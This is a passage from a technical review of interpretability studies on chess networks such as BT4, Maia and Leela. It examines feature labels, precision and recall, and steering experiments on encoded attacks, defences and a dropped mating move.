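| Empty, pawn | g7 and h7 | none |
| Pawn, knight | g7 | none |

If the feature were active on h7 in the last row, it would be ignoring the blocker.

Lin and colleagues label a layer 1 feature "Opponent knight blocks rook protection", and it is active on h7 in the same position. If the label is right, BT4 represents the blocked defence as well as the squares the rook does cover. But this feature isn't among the 21 with published precision and recall, so the evidence for the label is its most active examples and this one position.

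### Why recall is low

The rook feature misses about three-quarters of the squares it should mark. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to feature splitting, in which several features share one concept and each makes a finer distinction than the rule does. If four features each marked a different quarter of the squares on a rook's rank, each would have a recall of 25%, but together they would mark every square. Lin and colleagues also mention absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of the cases. For example, a knight-movement feature might not activate on squares from which the knight would give check, because another feature marks those.

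If splitting is the explanation, combining the precise features that each cover part of a concept should give much higher recall than any one of them, while precision stays high. The BT4 paper doesn't report such a test, but the Chess-GPT results include one. For squares that the opponent attacks, the F1 score rises from 0.71 for the best single feature to 0.93 for all precise features combined, as expected from splitting. For pins it falls from 0.33 to 0.20 and for forks from 0.38 to 0.13, because few features predict these properties with 95% precision. In Chess-GPT, splitting can explain the gaps in coverage but not the poor results on pins.

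The bishop features in BT4 look more like repetition than splitting. Lin and colleagues found a third one in layer 1, and the directions the three features add to the residual stream have pairwise cosines between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. The network seems to write nearly the same information about bishops in layers 1, 7 and 8. However, a repeated feature covers squares that the other copies miss only if it is active in different positions.

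The other possibility is that the label is wrong. Any narrow feature will have high precision and low recall under a broad label. A feature that was active on g7 whenever an enemy rook stood on f7 would have 100% precision as a rook-coverage feature, even though it only detected a rook on one square. Under splitting, other features must mark the rest of the rook's coverage, but if the label is wrong, there may be no such features, and the network may have no general representation of rook coverage.

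Another BT4 feature shows how much a label can leave out. Lin and colleagues describe it as marking squares of the same colour as the player's king, with 100% precision and 8.6% recall. This means that, on average, the feature is active on fewer than three of the 32 squares that fit the label. Yet their illustration shows it active on all 32 at once. If this is typical of its strongest activations, the feature must be inactive or weak in nearly all other positions, and the label omits some condition that determines when it is active.

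Some features seem odd only because they are poorly labelled. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* describes a Chess-GPT feature that at first seemed to mean "knight on e2 or e7". The feature was active for e2 when Black was to move and for e7 when White was to move, so a simpler label is "the opponent's knight is on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank".

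Some misses may come from the method. A feature counts as inactive when its activation is below 10% of the maximum, even if it responds weakly to every square it should. The limit of 30 active features per square can also exclude a feature where many others are stronger, which is most likely on squares involved in several relations. Lin and colleagues could check both effects by measuring recall at different thresholds and with a higher limit.

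### Features on the squares of Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the MLPs in layers 3 and 4 of an earlier version of Maia-3. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, it lets a feature in one layer help predict the MLP output of a later one. If aᵢ holds the feature activations in layer i, the predicted output in layer j is

ŷⱼ = Σᵢ (Wᵢⱼ aᵢ + bᵢⱼ), summed over the transcoder's layers i up to and including j

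A feature in layer 3 contributes to the predictions for both layers, so the transcoder does not have to learn the same feature twice when the model uses it in both. BT4 seems to use bishop movement this way.

The transcoder has 8,192 features. Monroe and colleagues labelled the first 20 in each layer by looking at the squares and positions where they were most active. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample and is better evidence of how common relations are than the BT4 table. Of the 38 features with published labels, 17 have labels that name an attack, a check, a pin or the control of a square, and six are labelled "not interpretable".

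Several of the labels are precise relations:

- an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends
- an enemy knight or bishop at the edge of the board, pinned to a rook
- an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop
- a square to which a knight can move to give check

The activity is strongest on the squares involved, such as the pinned piece's square. Monroe and colleagues also report features for forks, though forks don't appear in any of the 38 labels.

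The sample gives some evidence of feature splitting. Two of the 20 features in layer 3 have almost the same label, a square that pawns of both sides control. In layer 4, one feature usually marks squares that the player's bishop controls, and another marks such squares deep in the opponent's territory. The model seems to represent control of squares with separate features for different pieces and regions of the board.

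But these labels have not been tested the way the rules for BT4 were. Like the descriptions of the king's vector, they are based on the most active examples. A label such as "controlled by the player's rook or queen" would fit those examples equally well even if the feature ignored blockers, as long as its strongest activations happened to lie on open lines.

### Maia-2 and its 93 concepts

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, trained sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. Maia-2's convolutional layers turn the board into eight maps, and each map, rather than each square, becomes one token. Jiao and colleagues averaged the MLP's output over the eight tokens, so their features describe whole positions and have no location on the board.

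They used 93 concepts to decide which autoencoder to keep. Of these, 29 are properties such as checks, open files and possible captures on important squares, and 64 describe where pieces are. For each concept, they found the feature with the highest AUC, which is the probability that the feature is more active in a random position with the concept than in a random one without it. A feature unrelated to the concept would score 0.5. They kept the version with the highest total AUC, which had 16,384 features for each of the model's two layers.

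This is a sensible way to choose an autoencoder, but it isn't an independent test of the features, because the selection favours versions that happen to do well on the same 93 concepts. More than two-thirds of those concepts concern occupancy, so an autoencoder could have a high total even if its features for checks and captures were mediocre.

A separate set of 172 concepts focuses more on relations between pieces. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. This requires comparing two counts, so a feature that detected only a single attack would often be wrong. Jiao and colleagues ranked the features by AUC for each of these concepts, then multiplied the activations of the top few by up to 20. They used positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones, and where the best move addresses the concept, for example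 by defending the threatened piece.

In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while random features raised it only to 16.3%. At ratings where the model had previously gone wrong, the share of moves that failed to address the concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, compared with 83.8% for random features. The chosen features therefore affect how the model responds to a threat, but they do not necessarily encode the balance of attackers and defenders. In positions selected this way, a feature for "this piece should move" would improve the choice of move as well as one for "this piece has too few defenders".

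## How an encoded attack or defence changes the chosen move

Researchers can test whether a network uses an encoded attack or defence by changing only that relation and seeing how this affects a move that depends on it. Lin and colleagues did this with BT4 in a position where White can mate in one move.

### A mate that BT4 ranks second

These are the pieces that matter:

- White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3, pawns on f6 and g2, and apparently the king on g1.
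- Black has a king on h8, a rook on f7, a knight on g7, a pawn on h7, and apparently the queen on d7.

White mates by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). The king can't take the queen because the bishop defends it along an open diagonal, and the rook on f7 can't take it because the knight on g7 is in the way. If the bishop's diagonal were closed or the rook's path open, White would lose the queen for a pawn.

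BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%. It assigns the highest probability, 35.8%, to fxg7+, in which the pawn takes the knight with check, and 26.1% to Qxd7, which offers a queen exchange.

To find the features behind each move, Lin and colleagues steered the active features one at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. Steering changes the vector h on a square as follows:

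h → h + α · a · d

Here a is the feature's activation, d is its direction and α is the strength. An α of −1 removes the feature's contribution, and an α of −2 reverses its sign.

The researchers kept the 200 most influential features for each move and tested a few of them more closely. The table shows how the probability of Qxh7+ changed in these tests. Its last column gives the change in log odds, which makes changes from different starting probabilities comparable.

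| Change | Probability of Qxh7+ afterwards (%) | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cut attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.35 | −0.28 |
| Steer the bishop features with α = −2 | 0.7 | −4.05 |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.32 | −1.37 |
| Remove the feature that detects the g2 pawn | 90.6 | +3.17 |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7 | +3.31 |

Only the last two changes alter BT4's first choice. The others make a move that was already second less likely.

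### The bishop's route to h7

The three bishop features, the near-duplicates in layers 1, 7 and 8, are all active on h7 and draw on information from d3. Lin and colleagues set the attention weight from d3 to h7 to zero in these features and changed nothing else. The features' activity on h7 fell sharply, and Qxh7+ lost 5.4 percentage points. Information passed from the bishop's square to h7 thus favours the mate.

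The effect may be small because BT4 relies little on this information, or because other features also encode it. Lin and colleagues favour the second explanation, so they also tried an α of −2. Because the three directions are nearly parallel, subtracting extra along one also cancels some of what the others add.

The drop in Qxh7+ to 0.7% is hard to interpret. If the effect had only doubled, the move would have fallen to about 18%. With an α of −2, a feature contributes a negative amount of bishop control, which may never occur in BT4's normal play.

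To justify their steering strengths, Lin and colleagues steered ten random features in each of 100 positions, with α between −2 and 2. The strength and the effect had an average absolute correlation of 0.96, which they take as evidence that the response is roughly linear. But a strongly curved response can also give a high correlation. If the effect grew with the square of the strength, the correlation over the range from no steering to full removal would still be 0.97. They also steered only one feature at a time, so the test can't show what happens when several changes along almost the same direction add up.

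Repeating the test with a random direction of the same length would show how much of the collapse is general disruption. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) includes this control in a study of a language model that chooses moves in a board game. Steering along a direction related to the turn left the model's output intact, while random directions of the same size disrupted it. The study also copied late-layer activity between pairs of boards with different best moves. This switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, whereas activity from an unrelated board changed the prediction in only 12. Lin and colleagues report neither kind of control for the bishop features. As a simpler control for the knight head in Maia-3, Litman also removed each of the other heads in its layer.

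### A defence that isn't on the board

The rook-coverage feature in layer 0 is active on g7, where the rook defends the knight, but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7 without moving a piece. If the feature's label is right, BT4's vectors then falsely encoded that the rook defended the h7 pawn. The probability BT4 assigned to Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

This intervention is the most direct of the three tests of an encoded defence because it changes a relation without changing the encoded pieces. Its strength is also more realistic than an α of −2, since the activation comes from a neighbouring square in the same position.

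The effects on later features fit the interpretation as well:

| Feature on h7 | Layer | Fall in activation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight blocks the rook's protection | 1 | 100 |
| Queen check near the king, supported along a diagonal | 1 | 100 |
| Attack and defence around the pawns in front of the king | 1 | 100 |
| Target square for the queen | 8 | 100 |
| Capture of a pawn with check | 13 | 14.8 |
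| Square where the queen can give mate | 13 | 31.5 |

The first row makes sense because the knight blocks nothing if the rook already covers h7. But a fall of 100% can overstate a change. Only 30 features can be active per square, so a feature that weakens slightly can drop to zero if others overtake it.

In layer 13, the mate feature kept more than two-thirds of its strength. The rest of BT4's vectors still encoded the knight on g7, so later layers could have recomputed that it blocks the rook. This may also explain why Qxh7+ kept a probability of 9.32%, although it would be a terrible move if the rook really defended h7. Moving the knight off g7 on the actual board would open the rook's path and show how far the probability should fall. It would also rule out fxg7+, so the comparison would have to account for the missing alternative.

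If the feature's rule contains a misprint, as seems probable, and the feature actually marks knights that a rook defends, the copy would have indicated a defended knight on a square that holds a pawn. BT4 might then avoid the capture because of the conflicting information about the piece, as well as the defence.

The experiment also lacks a control. One is needed because, in the pin study, a related direction moved the predictions more than the pin direction did. Obvious controls would be to copy a different feature to h7 at the same strength, or to copy rook coverage to a square that plays no part in the mate. If either lowered the model's preference for Qxh7+ as much, the effect would not be specific to a defence of h7.

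### The pawn on g2

The pawn on g2 has no part in the mate, but when Lin and colleagues took it off the board, the probability of Qxh7+ rose to 91.7%. In the last intervention, they left the pawn in place and removed only the feature that detects it, with an α of −1. This had almost the same effect.

| Move | Original (%) | Pawn removed (%) | Pawn feature removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 28.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
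| fxg7+ | 35.8 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| Qxd7 | 26.1 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The match covers all three moves, so it is good evidence that BT4 relies on this feature to register the pawn. The bishop and rook experiments have no such comparison with a real change to the board.

However, the feature encodes occupancy, so removing it affects relations only indirectly, through what later layers compute from the missing pawn. The pawn is involved in at least two relations. It defends the queen on h3, and it shields the king from a rook on the g-file, which the rook on f7 can reach by recapturing on g7 after fxg7+.

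Lin and colleagues use both relations in their explanation. In their view, BT4 sees the queen as protected and the king as safe, and this makes it play too cautiously, a state they call "defensive fixation". They tested two links in this chain:

- A feature for queen exchanges, whose strength goes with whether the queen has protection, lost 37% of its activation on h3 when they removed the pawn feature. Steering the exchange feature with an α of −2 raised Qxh7+ by 3.62 percentage points and Qxd7 by 2.03.
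- A feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen moved from g2 to g7. Copying its g2 activation to g7 on the original board lowered fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%.

Both effects are far too small to explain the result of removing the pawn feature, which raised Qxh7+ by 61.8 points and lowered fxg7+ by 34.6. The exchange feature even has the wrong effect on Qxd7, which rose when Lin and colleagues suppressed that feature but almost disappeared when they removed the pawn feature.

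At least part of the change has a simpler explanation. Without the g2 pawn, White's queen loses a defender, and a rook that recaptures on g7 gives check if the g-file is otherwise empty. So removing the pawn makes fxg7+ a worse move, and BT4 may have been right to lower it.

The scores before the softmax suggest that the mating move, Qxh7+, became more likely both because its own score rose and because its rivals' scores fell. When Lin and colleagues removed the pawn feature, the score of Qxh7+ rose from 2.04 to 3.53, while fxg7+ fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and Qxd7 from 1.95 to −2.24. The rise in its own score alone would have taken the probability of Qxh7+ to about 64%, and the fall in its rivals' scores alone would have taken it to about 72%. Much of the gain therefore came from the lower scores of the rival moves, which are little evidence of how BT4 represents the mating attack.

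### One position among many

BT4 rarely misses a mate like this. Without search, it solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles, and its accuracy fell to 70.7% only for mates in five. Lin and colleagues present the position as a possible blind spot, so it is a poor guide to how BT4 usually handles attacks and defences.

The effects also look larger because three moves had similar probabilities. The copied rook feature lowered the log odds of Qxh7+ by 1.37. If BT4 had given this mate a probability of 99%, the same change would have lowered it to about 96%.

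The appendix adds four cases, which show a wider range of relations. In one, the opponent threatens mate on h7. A layer 13 feature on h7 encodes that a knight can defend the square, and a layer 14 feature passes this information to the square the knight must move to. In another, a check on c4 also stops a mate threat by the enemy queen. In a third, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, and the labels of the influential features include an open file for a rook and a diagonal on which an enemy bishop no longer attacks the knight.

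The remaining case is the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues had used as an example. Features on g6 encode that the enemy pawn on h7 covers the square, but BT4 still plays the knight there. Features on h4 represent the rook move that gives checkmate after the pawn captures the knight. An encoded defence therefore doesn't always count against a move, because the defending capture can be part of a winning combination.

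These accounts rest on the labels of influential features. Lin and colleagues don't report targeted cuts or copies for these cases like the ones around h7, so the cases are more useful for forming hypotheses than for testing particular relations.

### Features behind competing moves

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind BT4's two most probable moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured the overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the sets share 13 features, the overlap is 13/187, or about 7%.

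| Positions | Average overlap (%) | Shared features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05 | 13 |
| Top move leads by at least 80 points | 1.63 | 3 |
| Top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39 | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7 | 24 |
| Random sets of features | 0.17 | 0.3 |

The two moves thus depend mostly on different features, though they share far more features than random sets would. Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. Removing an earlier feature from one move's set also changes later features in that set much more than features in the other set. When the top move leads clearly, the average change is 67.1% within a set and 1.8% between sets.

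The lowest overlap may partly reflect noise. If one move leads by 80 percentage points, the other has a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues mainly trace moves above 25% because the results for less likely moves are noisier, and noise in the choice of features would also lower the overlap.

Leela's output design contributes to the separation too, because a move's score depends only on the final vectors of its start and target squares. The network turns these into a vector uₛ for the start and a vector vₜ for the target, and the score is their dot product:

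score(s → t) = uₛ · vₜ

Moves with different squares therefore must depend on different places in the last layer, whatever the earlier layers computed. Moves from the same square share one of the two vectors, which is consistent with their higher overlap.

Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random positions to measure how much influence is concentrated on a move's two squares. For each layer, they added up the influence of the features on the top move's start and target squares and divided it by the influence of the features on all squares. If influence were spread evenly, the ratio would be 2/64, or about 3%. It rose through the network and came close to 100% in the last layer. The design strongly encourages this result but doesn't guarantee it, because a move's probability also depends on the scores of other moves, and a feature on another square can still matter by changing those scores.

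For Qxh7+, the two squares are h3 and h7. The relations with the bishop and the rook could affect the move's score only if information about them reached one of these squares. The features that Lin and colleagues found place this information on h7, but that was not enough to make the mate BT4's first choice.

### When the right line loses out

*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* first appeared in August 2025. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek have since extended it to ask why a Leela network drops correct moves it has already found. They studied the network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead, and scored moves at each layer as if the network ended there.

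*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calls 8,648 puzzles "forgotten". In each, the network gives a probability above 50% to every one of the player's later moves in the solution, so it can continue the winning line once that line has started.

The model still used look-ahead in most of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues changed the vector on the square where the third move would land. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, this change reduced support for the correct first move more than 95% of trials with a random square did.

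They then cut the single weight in head L12H12 that links this square to the first move's landing square. Among 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer still favoured the correct move, the cut removed that move from first place in 29.9%, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other weight. So in many of these puzzles, the network had used the future move to find the correct move, which the final layer then discarded.

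To find out what replaced these moves, the researchers measured which kinds of move each layer prefers. They used terms from the evaluation function of the Stockfish engine, such as king safety and threats. For layer l and term c, the preference is

Δcₗ = Σₘ πₗ(m) · Δcₘ

where πₗ(m) is the probability that layer l gives to move m, and Δcₘ is how much the move changes the term. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers call this a safety prior, a general preference for safe moves that the network learned in training.

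To test this explanation, the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats in layer 13, just before it drops many correct solutions. This recovered 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had dropped. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved correctly from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than steering in 50 random directions produced. At the best steering strength, the network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved without steering.

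The training objective doesn't seem to require the safer moves. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training targets made an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to the resulting target than the final layer. A preference for safety may suit most training positions and carry over to puzzles, where the best move is often a sacrifice.

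The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that a safety prior overrides the solution. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it may make the network favour riskier moves in general, which would help whether or not look-ahead had already found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues confirmed that other Leela networks also lose solutions found in earlier layers, but they ran the causal tests on only one network and haven't identified the components that implement the preference for safe moves.
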